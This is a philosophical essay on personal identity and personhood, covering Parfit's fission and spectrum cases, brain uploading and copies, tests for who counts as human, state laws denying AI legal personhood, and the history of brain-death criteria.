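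Parfit supports Reductionism with evidence from patients whose surgeons had cut the fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In one test, an experimenter put a pipe, out of sight, into a patient's left hand and asked him to write with that hand what he was holding. He slowly wrote "PI". Then the other half of his brain apparently took over, guessed, and turned the letters into "PENCIL". The first half regained control, crossed out the ending and drew a pipe. Parfit thinks such a patient has two streams of consciousness, and that "one person with a divided mind" and "two people sharing a body" describe the same facts. A soul theorist has to say that there is a right answer, but it is hard to see how anyone could find it.

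### Parfit's fission argument

*Fission* is the case in which two or more later individuals continue one person. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, took his example from the philosopher David Wiggins. With Ana as the patient, the argument runs:

1. If surgeons moved Ana's whole brain into another body, the person who woke up would be Ana.
2. People have survived the destruction of half their brains. So Ana would also survive if the surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other.
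3. Now they transplant both halves, into two bodies, and Left and Right wake up. This cannot be as bad for Ana as death. Her relation to Left is just what it was in step 2, and Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure.
4. Ana is not Left alone or Right alone. The halves are exactly similar, so nothing could make her one of them rather than the other.
5. She is not both. If she were identical to Left and also to Right, they would be identical to each other, yet they could live at opposite ends of the earth without ever meeting.
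6. So Ana is identical to neither, but she has with each of them everything that ordinary survival contains. Identity is therefore not what matters in survival.

Parfit argues that psychological continuity is most of what matters in survival. Unlike identity, it can link one person to several later people, and it comes in degrees. We confuse the two because, so far, no one has had more than one such successor. In fission, one person becomes two, so the extra years of life run at the same time. Parfit writes that someone who regards this as death is like someone who thinks a drug kills him because it doubles his remaining years.

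In an example from a University of Notre Dame handout, surgeons must remove Ana's brain, and each half-transplant has a 0.6 chance of working. With one transplant, her chance of surviving is 0.6. With two, the chance that exactly one works is 0.48, and the chance that at least one works is 0.84. If identity is what matters and a double success means Ana doesn't survive, she should refuse the second transplant, because it lowers her chance of surviving from 0.6 to 0.48. But hardly anyone choosing for herself or her child would refuse it.

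The argument seems strong to anyone who grants the first step, that Ana goes where her brain and memories go. An animalist can reject that step and say that surgeons who move Ana's brain have moved an organ, and that she stays with the animal that lost it. Parfit concedes in a footnote that people who say this are not making a mistake, and that to persuade them he would need a different multiple transplant that puzzled them in the same way.

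W. V. Quine objected to looking for the requirements of being the same person in unprecedented cases, because he thought this credits words with a force beyond what past needs have given them. His objection is close to Waismann's point about open texture. Parfit answers that the cases provoke strong beliefs in us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves, not our words. That is true, but it doesn't refute Quine, since people could feel strongly about a question that has no answer, and Parfit thinks we do.

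### Replies that keep identity

One view is that Ana survives as a single person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit doesn't find this absurd, but he thinks it becomes intolerable once Left and Right have lived apart for so long that they could pass in the street without recognizing each other. Another view is that Left and Right are two people who together make up a third, Ana. Parfit points out that if they fought a duel, three people would be fighting, one on each side and one on both, and killing either Left or Right might count as both a murder and a suicide.

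In David Lewis's more careful version, a person is a whole series of momentary stages linked by psychological continuity. Two people can share all their stages up to the operation, just as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, Left and Right both existed before the operation, although it is convenient to count them as one person during that time. Neither begins or ends at the operation, and both keep their identities.

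In *Lewis, Perry, and what matters* (1976), Parfit replied that identity is still not the same as what matters in survival. Suppose Left dies the day after the operation and Right lives for forty years. Before the operation, Left and Right share a single stage, so Left's stage is linked to those forty years as strongly as Right's is. Left therefore has what matters in survival through someone who isn't Left. I think this defeats Lewis's attempt to make identity and what matters coincide, but it leaves his way of counting people intact.

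Robert Nozick's *closest continuer* theory preserves the idea of identity in another way. On this theory, Ana is whoever continues her most closely, provided the continuity is close enough and no one else continues her equally closely. If her brain dies and one upload starts, the upload may be Ana. If she survives the procedure, she is the closer continuer and the upload is someone new. If two identical uploads start together, they are equally close continuers, and Walker notes that the theory gives no way to choose between them.

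This view fits many people's reactions, but it makes Ana's survival depend on events elsewhere. If a technician starts a second upload in another building, Ana ceases to exist, even though the technician hasn't touched the first upload and it would notice nothing. The first upload would also have a motive to stop others from being run.

### Replacing Ana a little at a time

In Ana's second stage, doctors replace her neurons over several years, so there is only ever one candidate for being Ana. Parfit examined cases like this with two imaginary series of operations, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe. In the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man's brain in the first case, 2 per cent in the second, and so on up to 100 per cent, while his psychology stays the same. In the Combined Spectrum, they change more and more of both his body and his psychology, until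 in the last case the patient is a replica of Greta Garbo.

In Parfit's Combined Spectrum, a series of cases in which more and more of his cells are changed, he thinks the person at the near end is obviously him and the person at the far end obviously is not. If there must always be an answer, then somewhere in the series a few cells determine whether he lives or dies, though the people on either side of the line are almost exactly alike. Parfit finds that very hard to believe. He concludes that in the middle cases "would it be me?" is an empty question, and that someone who knows how much has changed already knows everything there is to know about the case.

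A defender of sharp lines can answer that every vague word, including "bald" and "heap", has a hidden boundary. This is a respectable theory of vagueness, but the boundary wouldn't help Ana's doctors because they couldn't find it.

On the psychological view, Ana clearly survives the replacement of her cells. On a bodily view, she might or might not. Living bodies replace their own matter all the time, and a person with a pacemaker is still an animal, but an animalist might think that no organism can run on an artificial nervous system. If so, the operations together end Ana's life, though no single operation does. Each technician can truthfully say that he replaced a few of a living woman's cells and that the patient was alive when he finished, so none of them would have broken a rule that forbids acts of killing.

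David Chalmers has used gradual replacement to defend uploading. He argues that if Ana survives replacement over years, she should survive it over hours, and eventually in one step. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, replies that "gradual uploading" is the wrong name for this process. A surgeon who swaps parts keeps working on one object, while a scanner sends information about it somewhere else. Goldwater compares uploading to faxing, which sends instructions for printing another sheet while the original stays in the machine.

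### Types and tokens

Goldwater concludes that uploading can preserve a mind only if the mind is an abstract object, as a novel is. A novel survives the burning of its manuscript if other copies exist, but a painting is lost when its canvas burns, however good the photographs of it are. Most theories of identity, including Locke's on Goldwater's reading, treat persons as more like paintings.

Walker accepts the comparison with books and argues that a person, like a book, is both a type and a token. A *type* is a pattern, such as *Hamlet*, and a *token* is an instance of it, such as the copy on someone's shelf. Walker thinks the bodily view is right about tokens and the psychological view is right about types. On this view, a destructive scan followed by a thousand uploads ends one token of Ana and creates a thousand others, but the type survives.

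To show that people care about the type, Walker imagines that Ana will have a severe stroke tonight that will destroy many of her memories. Aliens offer to make a replica without the fault in her arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. Most people Walker asked preferred that the replica survive. They might only have wanted to spare their families a burden, so Walker adds the condition that the choice is purely selfish. He argues that anyone who still prefers the replica must expect to survive as it, but he does not report asking people about this stricter version. In the ordinary Teletransporter case, the traveller gives up a token to avoid a few weeks in a spaceship, which may explain why people are less willing to do so.

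This account describes people's mixed feelings about uploading well, but it is less clear about how much two tokens may differ before they belong to different types. Ana changes every day, so the type has to allow some variation. Two uploads of her would also change every day, but in different directions, and at some point they would have only their early history in common.

### What the sample rule forbids

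The rule is *do not end a person's life*. Assume that the uploads are conscious and that each, considered alone, would be a person.

| View | The scan destroys Ana's brain and one upload starts | Someone deletes one of two running uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Animalism | Ends Ana's life | Ends the life of someone new |
| Closest continuer | Does not end it, if the upload is close enough | Ends the life of someone new, because the tie left no Ana |
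| Two people all along | Does not end it | Ends the life of someone as old as Ana |
| Parfit | About as good for Ana as ordinary survival | Loses whatever the other upload does not share |
| Type and token | Ends a token but not the type | Ends a token but not the type |

The views disagree much more about the scan than about the deletion. Deleting an upload that isn't Ana may still end a person's life, since the upload may be somebody else. Proving that the upload isn't Ana therefore doesn't show that its owner may delete it. On deletion, the views differ mainly about how much it destroys. If the rule protects only types, the owner can delete every upload but one.

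Parfit's view is hardest to defend in the version where Ana goes home. In his Branch-Line Case, the scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days while his replica lives on. Parfit argues that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. By the same reasoning, Ana would lose very little if the clinic scanned her and then killed her painlessly at the door, yet almost everyone would call that murder. Parfit's claim is about what she has reason to want for her future, while a law against killing also protects her say in whether she goes on living. Someone can accept his argument and keep the law, but can no longer justify it only by what death takes from the victim.

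An upload who is paused and later restarted loses time with her daughter but not her life. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that an emulation can count as survival for the person emulated, much as someone survives a coma and regains consciousness. They also think that moving a mind from one computer to another need not be objectionable if the mind consents. If an owner pauses an upload and never restarts her, the result for her is the same as deletion, although there is no moment at which he ends her life.

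*Merging* means joining two minds, human or artificial, so closely that it is unclear whether one or two remain. In a small example, Parfit imagines taking a physics exam with the ability to disconnect the halves of his brain by raising an eyebrow. With fifteen minutes left, he divides his mind, tries a different calculation in each half, and reunites it ten minutes later. He then remembers doing both calculations, though in each stream he was unaware of the other. It would be strange to say that two people had lived for ten minutes and died.

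Two uploads of Ana that ran separately for ten minutes could probably merge in the same way without breaking the rule. After ten years apart they would be two people, and the merged mind could not be identical to both, for the reason in step 5 of the fission argument. Lewis could say that the two people now share their later stages, so neither has died. For Parfit, the answer would depend on how much of each person remains. If Ana links herself to an artificial mind with a thousand times as many memories, the combined mind might continue her only slightly, even though nothing switched her off.

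### Counting identical copies

Suppose the clinic runs Ana's program on two computers for safety. Both receive the same inputs and stay exactly in step. Nick Bostrom asks whether there would be two streams of experience or one. He sets personal identity aside, because one person might have two experiences at once. *Duplication* is the thesis that there are two streams, and *Unification* is the thesis that there is one stream with two physical bases.

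Bostrom argues for Duplication on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no suffering, so suffering would give no one a moral reason not to do it. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already. Unification would then imply that no one can ever cause new pain.

He also argues that measurements in an infinite universe would tell us very little if Unification were true. The background radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, but some unlucky observers in an infinite universe will measure 3.1. We trust our reading because misleading ones are much rarer. Under Unification, each possible experience occurs exactly once, so misleading readings would be about as common as correct ones.

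These arguments make Duplication more plausible, though someone could accept Unification and look for another way to avoid the consequences. Duplication also has an odd result of its own, which Bostrom draws out by splitting a computer lengthwise:

1. The computer runs a conscious program on copper wires.
2. Someone imagines a plane along the middle of each wire. Nothing changes.
3. She slides a sheet of insulation into the plane, and does the same with every other component.
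4. She pulls the halves apart.

The process starts with one stream of experience and ends with two. Bostrom thinks the second appears at step 3, when the two halves begin to work independently. Before then, a blockage in one half would have sent current through the other. But the parts could be insulated a few at a time. If two duplicate components feed straight back into a shared wire, there is still one stream. As the independent stretches grow longer, pieces of a second stream appear. Bostrom concludes that the number of identical experiences need not be a whole number.

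Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one. The two computers in the clinic are independent, so on this view switching off the spare ends a stream of experience. But Ana loses no memory, plan or relationship, and Parfit could say that everything that matters in her survival continues on the other machine. The rule would forbid switching off the spare if it protects streams of experience, but would allow it if it protects what Ana cares about in surviving. Before copying was possible, nobody could end a person's stream of experience without also ending what that person cared about in surviving, or the reverse.

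### What people believe, and whether belief settles it

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers about some of these cases. Of those invited, 1,785 (23 per cent) took part. The figures for each answer include both those who accepted it and those who leaned towards it.

| Case | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
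| Digital emulation replaces the brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The psychological view of identity was the most popular, at 43.7 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent for the biological view and 14.9 per cent for the further-fact view. So some of those who favour psychological continuity probably think uploading kills. They may think continuity counts only if it has its normal cause, or they may doubt that the computer would have a mind at all. In the same survey, 67.1 per cent said John Searle's Chinese room, where a program manipulates Chinese symbols by rule, contains no understanding.

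Evidence about everyone else is more limited. When Walker informally asked students and friends whether they would enter the Teletransporter, most said no, usually saying that it amounted to suicide. In a survey of 1,007 people, those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their lives mattered were the least likely to morally approve of uploading. But someone could expect to survive uploading and still think it wrong, so disapproval doesn't show that they thought the upload would be a different person.

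Walker suspects that fear of the unknown explains some of the reluctance. Suppose scientists discovered that aliens had been replacing everyone's body with an exact replica every night. Few people would conclude that they had been born that morning and had no children or qualifications. That seems right, but it may only show that people won't give up their children and qualifications because of a theory.

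Bamford and Danaher think that such beliefs partly create identity as well as describe it. Their example is the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists search for a child they believe is the reincarnation of the previous Dalai Lama, using signs such as whether he recognises the dead man's possessions. Their belief gives the child the position, and monks then raise him in it, which gives him much of his sense of who he is. Bamford and Danaher expect uploads to become the people they claim to be in a similar way, if families and institutions treat them as those people. One of them thinks there is no further truth about identity, but the other suspects that this social account leaves something out.

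Their case is strongest for what they call the third-person perspective, which concerns roles, rights and duties. Whether the upload is still married to Ana's husband, owns her house and owes her debts does depend on what other people agree to recognise. Walker makes a related proposal that the law treat replicas as the originals. Otherwise, a murderer could become legally innocent by going through a replicator after the crime. But a legislature could make replicas answer for their originals' crimes without deciding that they are the same people.

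The social account is much less convincing about whether a destructive scan ends Ana's experience. If collective belief settled that question, uploading would be fatal in a society that agreed with the 54.2 per cent, and would become survivable if that society changed its mind, even if nothing changed in any brain or computer. An upload would also have the least protection where she needs it most, among people who have decided that she is only a recording.

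## Who counts as human when people are enhanced or merged with machines

A rule against killing can protect Ana's upload even if the upload is someone new, just as it protects a newborn baby. Conversely, if Ana survives the scan as an upload but the sample rule covers only living organisms, she loses its protection without dying. Whether an individual persists is therefore a separate question from whether she belongs to the protected class. People who write rules have to decide whether uploads are protected even if philosophers never agree on whether a person survives uploading.

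In Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots must not harm humans, but the people of the planet Solaria have taught their robots that only someone with a Solarian accent is human. The robots attack visitors from other planets, believing that this breaks no rule. The Solarians kept the prohibition on harm and changed only the test for who is human.

### Four tests of membership

A rule could define who it covers by species, by descent from present humans, by capacities such as reasoning and consciousness, or by whether a community recognises them.

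| Test | Enhanced people | Uploads | Merged minds | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | In, unless the changes create a new species | Out | A living human body is in, but not the machine joined to it | Out |
| Descent | In | Out if only birth counts, in if copying counts | In if one partner's descent is enough | Out, unless learning from human culture counts as descent |
| Capacities | In | In if they are conscious and can reason | In, perhaps as one person | In if they have the capacities |
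| Recognition | Depends on the community | Depends on the community | Depends on the community | Depends on the community |

The species test works well for ordinary enhancement. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller 2025) defines human enhancement as technology that takes someone's functioning beyond what is normal or gives her abilities that normal people lack. By this definition, a COVID-19 vaccine and an implant that lets a paralysed woman control a computer by thought are both enhancements as well as medical treatments. A rule that protected only unenhanced people would therefore already exclude billions, but neither a vaccine nor an implant changes anyone's species. At Ana's second stage, a biologist would presumably still classify a human body with an artificial brain as *Homo sapiens*. The test becomes unclear if the doctors go on to replace her body too, because at some point there is no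 organism left to classify.

If membership depended on descent, later generations would stay in the class even if they evolved into a new species. Two philosophers who write about existential risk, Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves, lean this way. Greaves thinks such evolution would not in itself be cause for concern, and Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to as part of humanity. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, points out that it is difficult to define "us" widely enough to include our descendants but narrowly enough to exclude dangerous AI systems. Limiting descent to biological organisms excludes the AI systems, but also Ana's upload. If copying a brain counts as descent, the upload is included, but someone could then argue that a system trained on human writing is also a descendant, in a looser sense.

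Alexander and Simon (2026) take the capacities approach in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They suggest six criteria for recognising an AI system as a *natural person*, the legal category that includes human beings: reasoning, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, consciousness or the capacity for feeling, a robust inclination to act morally, and the ability to make and keep promises. They leave open which of these are necessary, and they don't think any existing system qualifies.

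Newborns and some people with brain injuries would fail several of these criteria. Alexander and Simon avoid excluding them by setting separate standards for AI systems and humans. But two standards would produce odd results for uploads. A woman who breaks every promise is still a person in law, but her equally unreliable upload might not qualify. Backups could also count against the upload, because Alexander and Simon think persistent identity would be easiest to certify in a robot whose hardware holds its memory, serves no other mind and cannot be backed up.

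Another way to include newborns is to count potential as well as present abilities. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that some people defend the personhood of embryos this way, and that the same argument would cover an AI system likely to develop human characteristics. It also notes that the states that have denied personhood to AI have declared embryos to be people. A legislator could defend both positions by appealing to species, but not to potential alone.

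Unlike the other three tests, recognition covers no fixed set of beings. Ana's upload could count as a person in a town where her family and neighbours accept her, and as software in the next town. A community could also admit a popular AI companion and exclude an unpopular group of human beings.

### What would count as human extinction

Writers on existential risk worry about events that would wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. Sauchelli argues that we can't tell which events those are until we know what we are. If we are human animals, as animalists believe, we end when the animals do, but if we are minds, we might end earlier or later than the animals do.

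In one of Sauchelli's examples, the environment gets so bad that people can stay alive only by replacing almost everything except their brains or nervous systems with non-biological parts. They remember their old lives and may later return to living bodies. An animalist, even one willing to count future species as human, has to say that humanity went extinct, because the organisms did not survive the procedure. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree. If so, they should stop describing the danger as a threat to *Homo sapiens* and adopt a psychological view.

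Suppose that everyone on Earth goes through a destructive scan and eight billion uploads start running. On the animalist view, this is human extinction. On a psychological view that allows minds to run on computers, everyone has survived. On a third view, we are minds but the relevant mental states need living tissue, so the computers contain only very detailed records of the dead. An AI system instructed to prevent human extinction would have to stop the scans on the first and third views, but on the second it might have to speed them up if a plague were coming.

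Sauchelli notes that, on the psychological view, an event that broke everyone's chains of memory could also be an existential risk, even if it left every body healthy. If consciousness can exist in computers, some superintelligent AI systems might count as "some of us", so we might not be extinct in a world that contained only them. Killing everyone to bring about that world would still be a catastrophe. Sauchelli doubts that digital systems can have the right kind of consciousness, and adds that, like animals, they could deserve moral treatment without being some of us.

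This argument seems right to say that the theories disagree, but it moves too easily from individuals to humanity. Everyone who was alive in 1850 has died, yet humanity is not extinct. So even if the scans killed eight billion people, humanity might continue in the uploads, provided that they count as human. The sample rule would then prohibit the scans as mass killing, while a rule against extinction would permit them. Conversely, humanity could end even if every individual survived as an upload. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, because she thinks this is what we value about it. By her definition, humanity would end with the last body. Sauchelli objects that she gives no good reason why it should matter that the achievements belong to human bodies.

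### Personhood as a bundle

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a community confers because doing so is useful, and does not look for a correct test of who qualifies. The bundle includes obligations the person owes to others (responsibilities) and obligations others owe to the person (rights). Each bundle needs an address, meaning a stable way to identify the individual, communicate with it and hold it to account. A human being can be addressed through a body, a name and official documents, and a company through its registration and headquarters.

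Leibo and colleagues give two examples of the law treating something as a person for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Maritime law holds a ship itself responsible for harm it causes, and a court can arrest and sell it to pay for the damage, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In 2017 New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which the local Māori people regard as an ancestor, mainly to recognize what people owe to the river. Leibo and colleagues think that an AI system that earns its own server fees and outlives its owner may need to be treated like the ship, while a system that has advised a family for generations may need to be treated like the river.

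They take the idea of splitting up a bundle of rights from Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, whose work on property showed that someone can have a right to use land without a right to sell it. In Ana's case, a court could protect the upload from deletion and give her some of the savings, but leave the vote with the woman who went home, without deciding whether the upload is "really" a person. The court would still have to identify whom its ruling applies to, which is harder when three uploads use the same name or when two minds have merged and neither can be sued separately.

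Leibo and colleagues hold that all personhood, moral or legal, is a status that a community confers, and they regard the distinction between natural and legal persons as partly a relic. If so, a community can also separate the rights and duties that make up human personhood. Laws already do this to some extent, since children have a right to life but no vote. But officials who asked which rights are useful for which people might decide that a man whose memory depends on a company's implant should keep his debts but lose his right to refuse an update to it.

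A pragmatist can reply that rights have always depended on recognition in practice. Alexander and Simon accept that a state can block someone's access to rights by refusing to give her a legal identity, but they insist that it cannot take away her personhood. On the pragmatic view of Leibo and colleagues, calling someone a person is an emphatic political claim about what others owe her. An excluded group can make that claim, but it can't add, as Alexander and Simon's view allows, that the community is mistaken about what the group's members are.

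### The case for a fixed line

If rights belong to every member of the human species under a fixed rule, they don't depend on anyone's judgement of a person's abilities or usefulness. A woman with advanced dementia qualifies as fully as anyone else, and no new theory of consciousness could change that. This is a large advantage in a rule meant to protect people from those with power over them.

Ehrett (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that the American tradition reserved personhood rights such as free speech for human beings because of beliefs about their created nature. But because law develops by analogy, lawyers could build a plausible case for AI personhood from existing law. On this reasoning, a limited legal status for AI systems would soon expand.

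In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) conclude that personhood for frontier AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They argue that human-like rights require consciousness, which current artificial neural networks are unlikely to have because of their architecture. They also think that any consciousness these systems did have would be the wrong kind for personhood, and that the way frontier systems operate as swarms makes this problem worse.

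These are good reasons not to grant personhood to current AI systems, but they do not justify limiting it to *Homo sapiens*. An emulation of Ana's brain would reproduce its causal organisation, so an objection to the architecture of today's networks may not apply to her. The objection to swarms might apply if she ran as a thousand copies, but not if she ran as one. Anyone who would still limit personhood to the species needs a further reason to exclude her, and the most practical one is that uploads would be easy to copy.

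### Votes and incomes when people can be copied

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses the *principle of substrate non-discrimination*, taken from a 2014 paper by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which rules out species as a test of moral status. Under this principle, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. A companion principle rules out descent as a test by applying the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. If an upload is conscious and works as Ana does, these principles imply that her silicon substrate and unusual origin are no reason to give her a lower moral status, but neither principle shows that an upload is conscious.

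Equal status causes problems once people can be copied. If Ana, one of 1,000 voters in a town, makes 1,000 copies of herself and each can vote, there are 1,001 Anas and 999 other voters, so the Anas can decide every election by voting together. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) raises the same worry about a company that creates enormous numbers of digital "persons".

Incomes have a similar problem. Suppose the town divides $1 million a month equally among 1,000 residents, or $1,000 each. If a million uploads join them, everyone's share drops to just under a dollar, which might be enough for an upload to live on but not for a human. Dividing the money according to how much each recipient would benefit would be worse for the humans. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which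 is 120 times as much life.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have justified oppressing other human groups and abusing animals with positions similar to the view that humans may simply favour their own kind. They instead ask whether we would accept a restriction on ourselves in the same circumstances. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would probably limit births or make parents post a bond to cover the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably stop them from winning elections that way, perhaps by making the creator share her vote with her copies. Rules like these could apply to digital minds without discriminating against them.

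In the example, each Ana would have 1/1,001 of a vote. This seems fair on the first day, when they all want the same things. After thirty years they would have different jobs, friends and opinions, but each would still have a thousandth of her neighbours' political power because of a decision made before she existed. A person's vote does not shrink when her parents have another child. Limiting the number of copies in advance avoids this injustice, so it seems the better approach, although it restricts a freedom that people now have when having children.

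Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise over resources. From a total utilitarian perspective, giving humans 0.01 per cent and digital minds the rest would be about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. It might also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world much richer. Such an arrangement would be hard to keep stable once humans are a small minority. It would also need a rule for who gets the human share, since an upload of Ana has a claim to belong to either group.

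### Laws that deny personhood to AI

By September 2026, legislators in 12 American states had introduced bills to deny AI legal status, and four states had enacted them, according to a table from AI Frontiers. The table also includes an Ohio bill, which *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) listed as pending in June.

| State | What the text excludes | Does it cover an upload? |
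|---|---|---|
| Idaho, enacted 2022 | AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects | Unclear, because "artificial intelligence" has no definition |
| North Dakota, enacted 2023 | AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Utah, enacted 2024 | AI, inanimate objects and nine other classes, including plants and weather | Probably, as AI or as an object |
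| Tennessee, enacted 2026 | AI, computer algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine | Almost certainly, as a software program |
| Ohio, introduced 2025 | Any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognition and produce outputs by computation | Very probably |

Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) forbids granting personhood to anything on its list but preserves the status of companies that the state recognised before July 2022. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) stops courts, legislatures and agencies from granting or recognising personhood for anything on its own list. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) explains that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from the original bill and left only a general definition of "person" for reading other statutes.

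North Dakota's definition of a person shows how a rule can go wrong when it moves between ontologies. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* defines a person as an individual or one of several kinds of organisation, and excludes "an animal". *Other general definitions*, from the same code, defines an individual as a human being. Human beings are animals in biology, so a mind that translated the two definitions literally into biological terms could conclude that North Dakota has no human persons, though no judge would. Idaho and Utah avoided the problem by writing "nonhuman animal".

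Tennessee's legislators considered a species test and dropped it. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the original bill defined a natural person as an individual living member of *Homo sapiens* and defined "life" partly by growth and reproduction. An amendment in April 2026 replaced both definitions with the list of exclusions, and FastDemocracy's *HB 849* shows that the bill became law later that month. The enacted version doesn't specify how much of someone can be artificial before she counts as a machine. At Ana's second stage, when every neuron is artificial, a company that wanted to own her could at least argue that she is one.

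The bill's sponsors were not thinking about Ana. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions AI chief executives, chatbots that stood for election and deaths linked to AI companions. A judge who looked for the legislators' intention about uploads would find none, as in Hart's example of the toy car in the park. But the judge might exclude the upload without considering intention, because the term "software program" is plain enough.

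The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would affect her much more. It declares AI systems nonsentient for all purposes of state law, so evidence that the upload was in pain would have no legal effect on her status. Any marriage she attempted would be void. She could not own property, and the assets associated with her would go to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating her, probably the clinic. Her lawyer could argue that an emulation does not "simulate" thinking, because it produces thoughts through the same internal causes as a brain. But the bill also rules out considering an AI system conscious, which weakens that argument.

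Other states are moving in the same direction. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286* closely follows Utah's list. In September a Kentucky legislator proposed a law to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asked a state court to find Utah's law vague and unconstitutional.

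Walt Brooks, who sponsored the Utah law, summarized it this way: "It identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it." Liebman replies that this does not fit the usual legal theory, in which a person is anything that has legal rights or duties, including companies and ships. Brooks's summary also does not fit the law's text, which lists things that cannot be persons but does not guarantee that every human being is one. The law therefore does not protect against the unbundling of human personhood, which defenders of a fixed line have most reason to fear.

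An upload in Utah might still try to hold her savings through a company, since AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws leave open whether non-persons can run one. Ohio's bill would prevent this by barring AI systems from serving as directors or officers. Even where the arrangement worked, it would protect her savings better than her life, because the company's rights would not make deleting her a homicide. Alexander and Simon also point out that a state can dissolve a corporation it has created.

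The main effect of these laws, as AI Frontiers explains, is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood case by case. The Regulatory Review goes too far in objecting that they close the question permanently, since a legislature can repeal a statute by an ordinary vote. The effect on an upload is still serious, because she could not ask a court to decide what she is and could not vote to change the law.

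## What counts as a living body, from the ventilator to the brain implant

Most of the laws that protect Ana assume that people can tell a living body from a dead one, and a body from the equipment attached to it. In the 1960s, ventilators forced doctors and lawyers to redefine death. Brain implants are now making it harder to tell what is part of the body and what is equipment.

### How the ventilator divided death

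Without machines, when the brain, lungs or heart fails, the other two soon fail as well. The brain stem drives breathing, the heart stops when it runs out of oxygen, and a brain without blood dies within minutes. Before such machines existed, a doctor who found no heartbeat didn't need to decide whether death was the end of circulation or the end of the brain, because both had happened or were about to.

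In *Smith v. Smith* (1958), an Arkansas court took it as beyond dispute that someone who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead. A husband had died at the scene of a car accident, and his wife had died after 17 days in a coma. A petitioner argued that they had died at the same instant because neither had regained consciousness, but the court dismissed the argument.

Ventilators then made it common for a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had stopped working. Surgeons had also begun to transplant hearts. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog recalls that this raised doubt about whether the first donors were already dead or died because a surgeon took the heart.

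In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), a Harvard Medical School committee under the physician Henry Beecher proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Its two reasons were practical concerns rather than discoveries about what death is. The committee said that patients with destroyed brains burdened their families and hospitals and occupied beds that other patients needed, and that the old criteria could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs.

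The committee's tests were strict:

1. The patient does not respond to anything, including intense pain.
2. Doctors see no movement or breathing for at least an hour. If the patient is on a ventilator, they switch it off for three minutes and watch for any effort to breathe.
3. The reflexes are absent, and the pupils are wide and do not react to light.
4. A recording of the brain's electrical activity, if the hospital can make one, is flat.

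Doctors had to repeat these tests at least 24 hours later and rule out sedative drugs and a body temperature below 32.2°C, since either can make a living brain appear dead.

The committee also told doctors to declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator. Otherwise, they would be turning it off on someone who was still legally alive. The patient, the action and the outcome are the same in either order, so whether the doctor has legally ended a life depends on when the patient is declared dead.

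Beecher's committee argued that a missing heartbeat had been an accurate enough sign of death in the past because the brain soon died too. On this account, the old criterion was an indirect test for the death of the brain, and the new one tests for the same thing. But it is equally reasonable to say that by "death" people had always meant the end of breathing and heartbeat, and that the brain mattered only because it kept them going. Before the ventilator, both readings fit nearly every death, so past use of the word cannot show which is right.

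### From Bruce Tucker to a model law

In May 1968, before the Harvard report appeared, surgeons in Virginia took the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage after a fall and had reached the hospital about twenty hours earlier. Nobody had asked his family for consent. According to *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025), the family sued for wrongful death and lost in 1972, on the ground that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead. This was the first time an American court had accepted that definition of death. The new definition therefore first protected the surgeons, against the interests of Tucker, who could not speak for himself, and his family.

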